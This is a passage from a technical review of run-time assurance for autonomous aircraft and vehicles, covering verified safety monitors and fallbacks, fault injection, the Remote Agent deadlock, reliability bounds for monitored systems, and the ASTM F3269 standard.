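Let $S$ be the safety property and $G$ a condition under which the fallback can cope. The theorem states that $S$ always holds if three premises are true:

1. At the start, $S$ holds, and so does either $M$ or $G$.
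2. However the primary behaves between checks, $S$ stays true, and whenever $M$ is false, $G$ is true.
3. From any state in which $G$ is true, the fallback keeps $S$ true for as long as it runs.

The second premise is that the monitor triggers in time, and the third is the claim about the fallback. The program tests $M$ on the vehicle's true state and switches instantly, so the theorem accounts for the interval between checks but not for sensor errors or a stuck switch.

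In one example, a drone flies along a street towards an oncoming aircraft, and the two must stay more than $D$ apart either along the street or across it. The fallback accelerates the drone sideways at $A$, so it needs $\sqrt{2D/A}$ seconds to move a distance $D$. If each aircraft flies at up to $V$, the primary may stay in charge while the gap is greater than

$$D + 2V\left(\tau + \sqrt{\frac{2D}{A}}\right)$$

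With $D = 20$ metres, $A = 2.5$ m/s², $V = 15$ m/s and a check every half second, that is 155 metres. In the worst case, the gap shrinks by 15 metres before the next check and by 120 metres during the four-second sidestep, which leaves 20 metres. The model assumes that the other aircraft flies straight, so the proof would not apply if that aircraft dodged towards the same side of the street.

The team also proved a rule for handing control back once the aircraft have passed each other. Another rule shows that at least one run of the system returns to a state in which $M$ is true, but not that every run does.

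Another example is a fixed-wing aircraft that must stay inside a circular area. An unverified controller flies it inside an inner circle, and the fallback turns it back when it enters the surrounding ring. The ring must be wide enough for the turn and the distance flown before the monitor reacts. With an inner circle of radius 1,000 metres, a turning radius of 200 metres and a reaction distance of 10 metres, the ring must be about 230 metres wide, provided the aircraft turns the shorter way.

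The paper's simplest example contains a mistake. A drone follows a leader, and both fly at speeds that differ by at most $\Delta V$. In the worst case, the gap shrinks by $\Delta V\,\tau$ before the fallback takes over and by $\Delta V^2/2A$ while it brakes, so the fallback has to take over at $D + \Delta V\,\tau + \Delta V^2/2A$. The printed condition simplifies to

$$D + \frac{\Delta V^2}{2A} - \frac{A\tau^2}{2}$$

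which lets a slower monitor wait longer. With $D = 10$ metres, $\Delta V = 10$ m/s, $A = 2$ m/s² and $\tau = 0.5$ seconds, the fallback should take over at 40 metres. The printed formula gives 34.75, from which the gap could shrink to 4.75. PVS could not have accepted a proof of that condition for the model as printed, so the version in the team's PVS files presumably differs. But a programmer who copied the trigger from the paper would get an unsafe monitor with a machine-checked proof apparently behind it.

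### Injecting faults into a flight controller

Fault injection means deliberately breaking part of a system to see whether the rest still works. Bozzano, Fall and colleagues (2026) combined it with model checking in *Formal Analysis of a Fault-Tolerant Extension of the ROSACE Flight Controller*. ROSACE is an open-source model of an autopilot that controls an airliner's height and speed. The team commanded a climb at 2.5 m/s while the vertical-speed sensor, the airspeed sensor or both were faulty. The faults they modelled were extra noise and a steady drift of the reading towards zero.

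They wrote the requirements in temporal logic. For example, the vertical speed $v$ must come within 5 per cent of its target $v^*$ in 10 seconds and stay there:

$$\Diamond_{\le 10}\, \Box\, \big(|v - v^*| \le 0.125\big)$$

Other requirements limited overshoot, rise time and the remaining error.

A model checker used a simplified model to find a scenario for each combination of faults the team wanted to cover. A simulator then flew each scenario with the full aircraft model, and a program checked the recorded flight against the requirements. This guarantees that no requested combination is left out, but it does not prove that the requirements hold on flights that were not simulated.

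The team then tripled each sensor and added a voter. If all three readings agree within a tolerance, or if no two agree, the voter averages all three. If exactly one pair agrees, it averages that pair.

| Sensors and fault | Settles within 5% | Overshoot within 10% | Rises in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sensors, normal noise | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Single sensors, 10 times the noise power | No | Yes | Yes |
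| Single sensors, 100 times the noise power in vertical speed | No | No | Yes |
| Single sensors, slow drift | No | Yes | Yes |
| Single sensors, fast drift | No | Yes | No |
| Three sensors, one with 10 times the noise power | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Three sensors, one drifting slowly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Noise in the airspeed sensor alone stopped the vertical speed from settling, although ROSACE's designers meant airspeed control and vertical speed control to be nearly independent.

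Bozzano and colleagues report the voter's results only for zero or one faulty sensor in each group of three. Two sensors drifting at the same rate would agree with each other and outvote the healthy one.

The published voting rule also has a gap that inexact voting is prone to, because it does not cover the case in which the middle reading agrees with both of the others but they disagree with each other. The tests could not have exposed this gap because every healthy sensor in the model reports the exact value, so a single faulty sensor agrees with both of the others or with neither. Healthy sensors on an aircraft differ slightly, so a sensor drifting slowly out of tolerance would disagree with one of them before the other, which is the case the rule omits.

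### Checking a neural certificate in flight

If engineers can't find a control barrier function for a safety filter by hand, they can train a neural network to represent one. The network certifies safety only if it meets the mathematical conditions in every state. Checking 100 values of each of six state variables would require a trillion points, while 100 points might cover the path a vehicle takes.

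*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) therefore checks the certificate during operation. At each step, a monitor calculates a region containing every state the vehicle could reach within a set time, for any controller action within known limits. If the certificate fails anywhere in that region, the monitor signals the system to switch to a fallback.

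The warning has been proved to come early enough if each check finishes before the next begins and looks far enough ahead. Suppose checks start every 0.1 seconds and the fallback needs 5 seconds' notice. A check that starts now may take 0.1 seconds, and the system must rely on its result for another 0.1 seconds until the next result is ready. The check therefore has to look 5.2 seconds ahead.

The team tested the method on a simulation of one satellite approaching another. A conventional verification tool took 50 seconds to prove the smallest certificate correct and had not finished after two hours for a network with eight layers of 16 neurons. The online checks took less than 16 milliseconds on average, well within the 0.1-second interval, but the proof requires every check to finish in time. The checks also require more computation near the boundary of the safe set, where a late warning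 would matter most.

The conventional tool had shown that another network, with 16 layers, was wrong. The online monitor raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs with this network when it looked 4 seconds ahead, and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. The other 142 runs passed because a flawed certificate can still be correct along a particular path. Even a correct warning may leave the fallback too little time if the satellite is already close to the boundary.

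### Remote Agent's deadlock

Proofs about equations do not rule out mistakes in how concurrent tasks coordinate. Remote Agent had a planner, a diagnosis engine, and an executive that carried out plans and responded to faults. Bernard, Gamble and colleagues report in *Remote Agent Experiment* that Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on a Monday morning in May 1999. By about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, it had failed to order the ion engine to stop thrusting. The spacecraft was healthy, but two tasks in the executive were deadlocked, each waiting for the other.

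One task was supposed to sleep until another sent it a signal. Before going to sleep, it checked a counter to see whether a signal had already arrived. In flight, the signal came between the check and the sleep. It had no effect because the task was still awake, and the task then went to sleep. No second signal came, because the other task was waiting for a reply. The programmers could have prevented this by making the check and the sleep a critical section, a stretch of code that other tasks cannot interrupt.

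The deadlock had not occurred in over 300 hours of system testing on the ground. Tests are a poor way to find such errors because testers don't control the exact timing. If a fatal sequence has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in each run, 3,000 runs have about a 74 per cent chance of missing it.

A model checker can try every order in which the tasks might take turns. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how a NASA team had used a model checker called SPIN on another part of the executive in 1997. SPIN found five errors, and one of them, in a monitor, had exactly this pattern. The monitor could suspend itself just as the fault it was meant to detect appeared. The code that failed in flight did not exist yet, and the team was evaluating SPIN rather than checking the whole executive.

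After the deadlock, the team set out to find its cause over a weekend without help from Remote Agent's developers. Some members picked out about 700 suspicious lines of code. Others modelled those lines and ran a model checker, which found the deadlock. The test was not blind, because the team knew that the failure involved communication between the planner and the executive, and some members recognised the pattern from 1997.

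In the 1997 study, turning 3,000 lines of code into a 500-line model took about 12 person-weeks, and checking the model took about a week. The model has to be small because each variable multiplies the number of states. A 16-bit counter can multiply it by 65,536, so in 1999 the team used a counter that went only from 0 to 2. They had no proof that such simplifications preserved every error. Menzies and Pecheur describe a less demanding alternative, in which a program searches the record of a successful run for patterns that could cause a deadlock under different timing. It can handle much larger programs but checks only the runs it is given, and it can raise false alarms.

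Remote Agent's developers wrote a correction within days, but mission managers chose to rerun the old code because nobody had tested the correction enough. The deadlock did not recur. During the rerun, however, a message about the engine's state was lost on its way to Remote Agent, so its record of that state was wrong. The error did no harm, but a proof that assumed reliable message delivery would not have covered it.

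### How NASA assesses fault management

Analysts in NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program check critical software separately from its developers. According to Fitz, they ask whether the software will do what it should, whether it will avoid doing what it shouldn't, and whether it will respond as expected under adverse conditions. The last two are the difficult ones for fault management.

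The analysts first rank the software's functions by how much harm a failure could do, and fault management usually ranks near the top. They then set objectives and choose methods. They trace requirements to code and back, run tools that look for coding errors, and write their own tests of abnormal conditions. They pay particular attention to responses that could damage a healthy spacecraft, such as restarting a processor at the wrong moment. Finally, they report their conclusions and the assumptions behind them.

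For large systems, engineers can build a database that links each possible fault to its monitors and responses. They search it for situations in which two responses might compete for the same equipment, examine those by hand, and write tests for the ones that are too complicated to analyze that way. This helps because developers usually don't test combinations of faults. A spacecraft with 100 possible faults has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

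Fitz also found that the developers' own fault analyses almost always left out some software faults. Another weak point is that engineers often switch monitors off during launches and engine burns, when normal readings would look like faults. An analyst has to confirm that each monitor comes back on and that the faults it was meant to catch can't happen while it is off.

The result is a reasoned judgement that depends heavily on the developers' documentation. Fitz notes that documentation spread across many subsystems makes it hard even to compile a complete list of monitors.

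### Whether the problem has only moved

One objection to all this work is that fault management just moves the verification problem from the controller to the monitor. For the vehicle approaching a wall, this is clearly worthwhile, because the monitor and the fallback stay simple however complicated the primary controller becomes.

The difficulty of verifying a fault-management layer depends less on the number of monitors than on the number of different responses. The X-62A's safety trips monitor more than 200 limits but all lead to the same response, so engineers can check each limit separately. If each of 200 monitors had its own response, there would be 19,900 pairs of responses that might interfere.

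As a fault-management layer becomes more complex, it eventually becomes as hard to verify as the controller it guards. Designers add responses because they want the vehicle to do more than stop. Fitz observes that the more a spacecraft has to keep working after a fault, the more monitors and responses it needs. NASA's Decision Maker reconfigures a drone, plans new routes and simulates them, so it is itself a complicated autonomous program. A monitor also becomes more complex if it needs machine learning to recognise pedestrians, or exceptions to avoid false alarms.

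One solution is to put a simpler layer around the complicated one. Deep Space 1's ordinary fault-protection software could shut down all of Remote Agent with a single command. Remote Agent had the first chance to respond to a fault, but if it took too long, the ordinary software would end the experiment and handle the fault. The mission could therefore risk flying an executive that still contained a known deadlock.

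That works if the outermost layer has something simple and safe to do. A spacecraft cruising between planets, for example, can usually wait. The damaged Aberdeen jet could not wait, and any fallback able to fly it would have had to adapt to the missing wing, so engineers would still have had to verify an adaptive controller.

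## Calculating how much a monitor adds to safety

Where a simple fallback does exist, engineers can ask how much it and its monitor reduce the accident rate. If a controller mishandles one situation in 1,000 and the monitor misses one in 1,000, engineers can multiply these rates to get a joint failure rate of one in a million only if the two fail independently, which they have no good reason to expect.

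### Hard situations are hard for both

Suppose 1 per cent of situations are difficult, perhaps because of low sun or heavy snow. The controller and the monitor each fail in one difficult situation in ten and never in an easy one, so each fails in one situation in 1,000 overall. But they fail together in 1 per cent of the difficult situations, or one in 10,000 of all situations. That is 100 times as often as multiplication suggests. The general formula is

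$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_A\, p_B + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the overall failure probabilities, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the failure probabilities in a particular situation, and the covariance measures how far these rise and fall together. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, point out that engineers typically don't know the covariance and can't easily estimate it.

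Systems built by separate teams can still fail on the same case. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an accident in San Francisco in which a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw them under a self-driving taxi, which dragged them several yards. They doubt that any test set would have included such a case, so two independently trained vision systems might both have mishandled it.

Measuring the monitor's miss rate directly has a different drawback, because the rate depends on the controller. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) paired a learned driving controller with an emergency-braking monitor in a simulator. They tested the controller at five stages of its training on the same 2,400 scenarios, without changing the monitor. The table compares the two safest controllers.

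| | Second stage | Fifth stage |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Share of crashes the monitor prevented | 75% | 58% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.154 | 0.174 |

After extra training, the controller crashed less often on its own, but the car crashed more often when the controller and monitor worked together. The later controller avoided many of the crashes that the monitor could have prevented, and a larger share of the remaining crashes were too hard for the monitor to prevent. An engineer who combined the new controller's crash rate with the prevention rate measured with the earlier controller would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, which is 39 per cent too low. The simulated car was far too unsafe for these figures to apply to real vehicles, but they show that a measured prevention rate may not hold after a software update.

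### A channel that might never fail

Littlewood and Rushby's method of avoiding the covariance began with Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The main system runs about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of faults. It was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The other system is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might contain no design faults.

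Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect". Perfect means that it will never violate the critical safety properties, however long it operates. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a random demand, and $p_B$ the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect. If B is perfect, the system can't fail. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, that it fails every time A does. Then

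$$P(\text{system fails}) \le P(\text{A fails and B is imperfect}) = p_A \times p_B$$

Multiplication is valid here because B's imperfection is a property of its design, which is the same for every demand. Once $p_A$ is known, learning that B contains a fault somewhere does not change the probability that A will fail on this demand.

The result comes with conditions:

- The safety properties must be the right ones. A valid proof of correctness is not enough, because the specification may be wrong.
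- The channels must share very little, since the bound leaves out any common sensor or switch.
- Nobody has found a fault in B during final testing. If someone does, B is imperfect, and engineers have to replace it and assess the replacement afresh.
- Hardware breakdowns need a separate calculation.

There is also a subtler difficulty, because nobody knows $p_A$ and $p_B$ exactly. If A fails a test because its developers misread a requirement, an assessor will reasonably start to doubt B as well. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability $C$ that some shared mistake defeats both channels, which gives approximately

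$$P(\text{system fails}) \le C + P_A \times P_B$$

where $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the assessor's estimates. With their illustrative values of $C = 10^{-5}$, $P_A = 10^{-3}$ and $P_B = 10^{-2}$, the bound is $2 \times 10^{-5}$. Improving both channels to $10^{-4}$ would cut the product to $10^{-8}$, but the total would still be about $10^{-5}$.

A later method avoids $C$ by asking the assessor for confidence levels and applying the rule "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95 per cent sure that $p_A$ is below $10^{-4}$ and 90 per cent sure that $p_B$ is below $10^{-4}$, they can be 85 per cent sure that the system's failure probability is below $10^{-8}$. That leaves a 15 per cent chance that it is higher, with no limit on how much higher.

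### From demands to flying hours

A reactor's protection system waits for rare demands, whereas a flight controller runs continuously and occasionally does something hazardous. Suppose it becomes hazardous at a rate $F_A$ per hour. In a short time $\delta t$ the chance of this is $F_A\,\delta t$, and by the same argument the chance that it happens and the monitor misses it is at most $F_A\,\delta t \times P_B$. Dividing by $\delta t$ turns this back into a rate. Adding $M$, the rate of hazards that come from something both channels share, gives

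$$\text{accident rate} \le M + F_A \times P_B$$

Littlewood and Rushby analyse a monitor that only raises an alarm, leaving another system to respond. In run-time assurance, $P_B$ must therefore cover the monitor, the switch and the fallback together.

Take a primary controller that becomes hazardous once in 10,000 hours, and a 1 in 1,000 probability that the monitor and fallback are imperfect. If they share nothing with the controller, the bound is

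$$10^{-4} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-7} \text{ per hour}$$

or one accident in 10 million hours. That is a thousand times better than the controller alone, and still a hundred times short of one in a billion.

This bound is an average over monitors that might have been built. A hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would meet 30 hazards a year. The average for this fleet is 0.03 accidents a year, but the actual number would be zero if its monitor is perfect and, in the worst case, 30 if it is imperfect.

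If 1 per cent of the hazards defeat both the controller and the monitor, for example because both rely on the same airspeed sensor, then $M = 10^{-6}$. The other 99 per cent still contribute about $10^{-7}$, so the total is $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$, or one accident in about 910,000 hours.

| Share of hazards that defeat both | Bound per hour | Hours per accident |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.0 \times 10^{-7}$ | 10 million |
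| 0.1% | $2.0 \times 10^{-7}$ | 5 million |
| 1% | $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 910,000 |
| 10% | $1.0 \times 10^{-5}$ | 99,000 |

In the 1 per cent case, even proving the monitor perfect would reduce the rate by only 9 per cent, so the money would be better spent on a second airspeed sensor. For this controller to reach one in a billion, no more than one hazard in 100,000 could get past the monitor for any reason. Littlewood and Rushby believe that good design can make $M$ small, but no one can confirm a share that low by counting.

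Littlewood and Rushby describe an airliner on which the fuel computers and their monitor shared a single line of warning logic. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London flamed out because their tanks were empty, though there was plenty of fuel in other tanks. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one judged healthier was in charge of the pumps, but a fault prevented it from sending commands. An independent device monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its low-fuel alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers had blocked the alarm to avoid false warnings.

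### Takeovers that nobody needed

A monitor can also cause accidents, by taking over when nothing is wrong. If unneeded takeovers happen at a rate $F_T$ and each has a probability $h$ of causing serious harm, the complete sum is

$$\text{accident rate} \le M + F_A P_B + F_T\, h$$

If unneeded takeovers happen once every 1,000 hours and one in 10,000 of them causes an accident, they add $10^{-7}$ accidents per hour. This doubles the bound in the example without shared hazards.

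The monitor adds less safety as the controller gets better. If the controller became hazardous only once in 10 million hours, the monitor would prevent almost $10^{-7}$ accidents an hour and cause $10^{-7}$, so it would add no safety. If the controller became hazardous a tenth as often as that, the aircraft would be safer without the monitor. Rushby calls false alarms a "danger as well as nuisance" in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*.

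The chance that a monitor is perfect also lowers the expected rate of false alarms, because a perfect monitor never takes over through a fault of its own. Littlewood and Rushby suggest testing could show that even an imperfect monitor would raise a false alarm at most about once in 1,000 hours. If the probability of imperfection is 1 in 1,000, the average rate would be at most about one in a million hours. However, sensor noise can cause false alarms even when the monitor's program is flawless, as in the earlier example with 11 false alarms an hour.

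A monitor can also do harm if its rule is badly chosen. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible, and therefore as evidence that a data bus had failed. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the monitor triggered a reset of the bus, which temporarily blanked the main flight displays during the recovery. The monitor met its requirements, so Littlewood and Rushby class the problem as one of fidelity, meaning how well the monitored property matches the event it stands for. Fidelity varies between situations, and engineers have to measure it as a reliability.

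Measuring $F_T$ means deciding which takeovers were unneeded, but once a monitor takes over, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. If a car brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been pointless. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to use the data recorded before the intervention to simulate what would have happened without it. The answer then depends on the simulation, including its assumptions about how other drivers would have reacted.

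In Salako and Muhammad's example, a log of 50,000 monitor decisions contains two false alarms and two missed hazards. If only ten of those decisions involved a real hazard, the monitor missed a fifth of the hazards, even though it made only four errors in total. Many logs record only the total number of errors, not how many were of each kind. Salako and Muhammad show that such data can support dangerously optimistic claims even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

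### Combining confidence with experience

Both the bound and its weaknesses turn on the probability that a piece of software is free of faults. The same probability also helps to predict how long the software will run without failing. If $p$ is the probability that it has no faults, and $q$ is its chance of failing in any hour if it does have some, then

$$P(\text{survives } n \text{ hours}) = p + (1-p)(1-q)^n$$

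The first term doesn't depend on $n$, so with $p = 0.9$ the software has at least a 90 per cent chance of running for a billion hours without failing. No feasible amount of testing could show this. But as Rushby notes, an authority that approved ten aircraft types on this basis should expect one of them to have faults, so it also needs evidence that a faulty one would not fail soon.

Operating experience supplies some. After $r$ hours without a failure, Bayes' rule changes the prediction to

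$$P(\text{survives } n \text{ more}) = \frac{p + (1-p)(1-q)^{r+n}}{p + (1-p)(1-q)^{r}}$$

Nobody knows $q$, but Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, proved that there is a worst value. If $q$ were large, the software would probably have failed already, and if it were tiny, the software would probably survive the future too. The dangerous values lie in between. For $p = 0.9$ and 10,000 hours of experience, the worst case for the next 10,000 hours is software that fails about once in 14,000 hours. Using the worst value of $q$ each time gives these guaranteed minimum chances of survival:

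| Initial confidence in no faults | Next period a tenth as long as the past | Equally long | Ten times as long | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97.4% | 82.8% | 59.6% | 50% |
| 90% | 99.6% | 97.4% | 92.7% | 90% |
| 99% | 99.96% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99% |

Operating without failure greatly increases confidence about the near future but adds almost nothing about the distant future. For example, Bloomfield and Rushby write that someone who is 95 per cent confident in the software and sees $n$ hours without failure can expect another $10n$ without one. The formula gives at least a 96 per cent chance of that, but the initial confidence alone gave 95 per cent, so the test hours added little more than one percentage point.

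They use the tenfold rule for what they call bootstrapping. Ten thousand hours of testing justify the first 100,000 hours in service, when there are few aircraft, and those hours then justify the next stage. They accept that early passengers face a higher risk per flight than later ones but consider it tolerable. The reasoning also requires the future to resemble the past, so after a software update or a change in operating environment, the earlier hours may no longer justify the next stage.

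A single failure reduces the probability of fault-freeness to zero, and *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) finds that the guaranteed chance of long-run survival then falls to zero as well. Strigini and Povyakalo defend this apparent fragility on the grounds that engineers who find a design fault in critical software normally withdraw the software and start again with a corrected version.

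The formula also treats each hour as an independent test, but a thousand hours of cruising in calm air may amount to one test repeated a thousand times. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, produce seriously misplaced confidence. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), an assessor who doubts that the tests are independent can eventually become less confident that the software meets a failure limit as successful tests accumulate, unless the assessor thinks the software might be fault-free.

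For an adaptive aircraft, the formula works much better for the monitor than for the controller. When the controller learns, this changes both its $q$ and the mix of hazards that reaches the monitor, as in the driving simulation. The monitor's past record then no longer predicts its $q$ well. The monitor's $p$ is unaffected, because a monitor with no faults handles any mix of hazards.

### Where the confidence comes from

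Bloomfield and Rushby, in the 2025 revision of their report, argue that this confidence has to come from understanding how a system works. Testing alone cannot establish the required failure rates, for the arithmetical reasons given at the start. Even to support a modest claim of one failure per 1,000 demands, engineers must draw tests at random from real operating conditions, judge each result reliably, and see no failures. They therefore also identify the hazards, establish why the design deals with each one, and check that the code implements the design and adds no harmful behavior. If this work justifies a high $p$, a feasible amount of testing can supply the remaining evidence.

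Learned components don't fit this scheme, because training produces millions or billions of numerical weights and no design that anyone can follow. Researchers have linked some groups of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider this far short of the understanding that assurance needs. They prefer to assume as little as possible about the learned component and rely on a guard that people can understand. They contrast this with what they call the "trustworthiness" perspective, which tries to make the learned component itself reliable through careful training and testing, though they see merit in both.

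How much a guard adds to safety depends on what it has to perceive. A conventional navigation system can tell whether a drone is inside its permitted airspace, so the whole guard can be conventional software and a claim of possible perfection is credible. A guard that relies on machine learning to recognise pedestrians has no well-founded $p$ either. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore use it only as a middle layer, to reduce how often a crude but well-understood emergency brake has to act.

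Littlewood and Rushby argue convincingly about where confidence should come from, but their argument is much weaker on how to quantify it. They regard probabilities of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 as credible, but admit that nobody has experience of assessing them. Strigini and Povyakalo observe that experts judge probabilities well only when they make frequent predictions and soon learn the outcome, as weather forecasters do. An expert in critical software sees few products and never learns for certain that one was free of faults.

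Confirming the 1 in 1,000 figure with 95 per cent confidence by counting would take about 3,000 comparable monitors, all without faults. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* proposes using the operating records of similar earlier systems, but few developers have built even 30 such systems. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, work with a "quasi-perfect" channel, whose faults, if any, almost never cause a failure. Quasi-perfection is easier to support than freedom from faults, because a long record without failures is evidence for it. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, propose experiments to test whether confidence in fault-freeness leads to sound predictions.

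There are reasons to be wary of small estimates of the probability that a monitor is imperfect. Experts wrote both the reversed switching rule in the run-time assurance tutorial and the drone-following trigger that let a slower monitor wait longer, though each was only a line or two long. Those mistakes were in print and may never have reached any software, but mistakes like them make a monitor imperfect. If the true probability of imperfection were 1 in 10, the controller in the worked example would have a bound of one accident in 100,000 hours. The monitor would still be well worth having, since the figure for the controller alone is one in 10,000 hours.

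## What aviation standards and regulators accept

Aviation authorities expect more evidence from an applicant the worse a failure would be. They do not ask how likely a monitor is to be imperfect. Each severity class, from catastrophic to no safety effect, has a matching design assurance level, from A to E. For software, the level determines how many of DO-178C's objectives the developers must meet and how many of those someone other than the author must check.

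| Worst effect of a failure | Level | Objectives | Needing an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 71 | 30 |
| Hazardous | B | 69 | 18 |
| Major | C | 62 | 5 |
| Minor | D | 26 | 2 |
| No safety effect | E | 0 | 0 |

The levels measure effort, and meeting all 71 objectives does not establish any particular failure rate. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a similar scale of four "safety integrity levels" used in other industries. It adds that tolerable risk depends on the context, so the same aircraft may face different limits in military and commercial service.

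### Whether a monitor can lower the level

A neural network that flies a small passenger aircraft and could crash it must be built to level A if nothing backs it up. With a monitor and a fallback, the network can cause a crash only if it does something dangerous and the monitor or fallback fails to stop it. The developer would therefore like to build the network to a lower level.

The standards body SAE International allows this up to a point in ARP4754A, its guidance on developing aircraft systems. If two independent parts must both fail to cause a catastrophe, the developer may build both to level B, or one to level A and the other to at least level C. Dropping to level C removes most of the independent checking for a conventional autopilot. It helps much less with a controller that learns in flight, because level C software still needs low-level requirements and tests against them, and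 nobody can write those for a gain the aircraft has yet to learn. They stop being required only at level D.

Run-time assurance would let the developer go further and put an entirely unassured controller behind the monitor. One published aviation standard describes how.

### ASTM F3269

The standard comes from ASTM International, another standards body, but the idea came largely from NASA. Hook and Skoog trace it to research on ground-collision avoidance that began in the mid-1980s. Between 2012 and 2017, NASA restructured the collision-avoidance software to suit any type of vehicle and began working with the FAA on versions for light aircraft and small drones. NASA then developed EVAA, an architecture with multiple monitors. According to the slides, the FAA was delighted to find "the golden ring for certifying autonomy". ASTM formed a working group to capture the EVAA concept in a standard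 and published the first edition in October 2017.

The first edition of ASTM's run-time assurance standard covered only unmanned aircraft. The second, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), dropped "unmanned" from the title. It was still written with drones in mind, but it may also be used for some aspects of crewed aircraft and for ground systems. A human may act as either the primary controller or the fallback. The standard offers run-time assurance as an "alternative to design-time assurance".

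Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues helped to draft the second edition of the standard and explain the reasoning behind it in *ASTM F3269*. The standard's architecture has five kinds of component.

| Name in F3269 | What it does | Assured? |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Acts as the primary controller | No |
| Input manager | Checks incoming data for consistency before the other assured parts use them | Yes |
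| Safety monitor | Detects misbehaviour and selects a response | Yes |
| RTA switch | Connects the selected output to the aircraft | Yes |
| Recovery function | Acts as the fallback; there may be several | Yes |

The input manager lets a designer use cheap sensors. For example, it might compare the position from an uncertified GPS receiver with that from the inertial unit, and pass it on only if the two agree. In the draft, the primary controller's output bypassed the input manager and went straight to the monitor and the switch, and the working group was still debating whether to reroute it. They were right to worry about unchecked output, since the F-15 research network produced "not a number".

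The draft requires the developer to work out which assurance level the complex function would need, and to meet that level in every component that bounds the function. If the neural network in the passenger aircraft would have needed level A, its monitor, switch and fallback need level A. The aircraft as a whole still needs as much rigour, but the developer applies it to components that are smaller and simpler than the network.

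The other central rule concerns coverage. At every operating point where the primary controller may fly, there must be a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a fallback that can keep the aircraft safe. If $O$ is the set of points where the developer wants to operate, $M_i$ the points where monitor $i$ works, and $R_i$ the points where its fallback works, the permitted set is

$$O_{\text{permitted}} = O \cap \bigcup_i \,(M_i \cap R_i)$$

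Suppose a developer wants a drone to fly at 0 to 30 m/s. The monitor depends on an airspeed sensor that works only above 8 m/s, and the fallback can't recover the drone above 25 m/s. The drone may then fly only between 8 and 25 m/s. To use the rest of the range, the developer must add, say, a second monitor for hovering and slow flight and a better fallback for high speed.

This rule works well for operating points that a pilot or planner chooses, but not for damage like that to the Aberdeen jet. A developer who can't find a fallback for an aircraft missing most of one wing is supposed to forbid operation in that condition, but forbidding it can't prevent the damage.

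### The examples in the appendices

The appendices work through several applications, starting with ground-collision avoidance. Two of the others involve controllers that learn in flight.

A software specialist at the FAA contributed an autopilot for light aircraft that keeps learning as it flies. If it attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, a conventional recovery function takes over. As a further backup, the pilot can disengage the autopilot or take hold of the yoke.

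The second comes from an experimental aircraft that has flown in various forms for two decades. A multi-layer neural network learns how the real aircraft differs from its designers' model. The fallback is a safety pilot who takes over when something looks wrong. The 2021 edition treats flights within the pilot's sight separately from flights beyond it, which is sensible when the pilot monitors the aircraft by eye.

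Nagarajan and colleagues describe both learning controllers as having a human as backup. Neither example shows how a crewless aircraft could rely on run-time assurance alone while its controller adapts.

The German Aerospace Center's example needs no pilot, and its fallback is much more drastic. A cargo drone flies at low altitude over unpopulated land. If it breaches its geofence, the system ends the flight before the drone can reach a town, though the operator may lose the drone. Because so few people are at risk, the whole operation also starts with a lower assurance requirement.

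### What the applicant still has to supply

ASTM gives developers a three-step procedure: derive requirements from F3269, write them into the specification of the aircraft or other system, and verify and validate them in that system. The third step involves the hard engineering. F3269 requires safe boundaries, but developers must calculate them. The applicant must also decide which "larger system" the argument covers, such as the whole aircraft or just its engine control. The certification authority has a say in that decision.

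When there are several monitors, the standard requires a clear priority logic and an unambiguous signal to the switch, but it does not specify how to settle conflicts. The committee discussed whether a monitor should check that a fallback is healthy before choosing it, but left this out of the requirements as too prescriptive. That seems a pity, given that on Ariane 5 each inertial unit shut down regardless of the other's state.

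ASTM says that developers can upgrade the complex function after approval with little recertification. That follows if the proof covers any behaviour the primary controller could produce, as in the theorem from NASA's Langley team. But an upgrade can undermine a case that rests on the monitor's measured success rate, because that rate can fall as the controller improves, as it did in the simulated driving tests.

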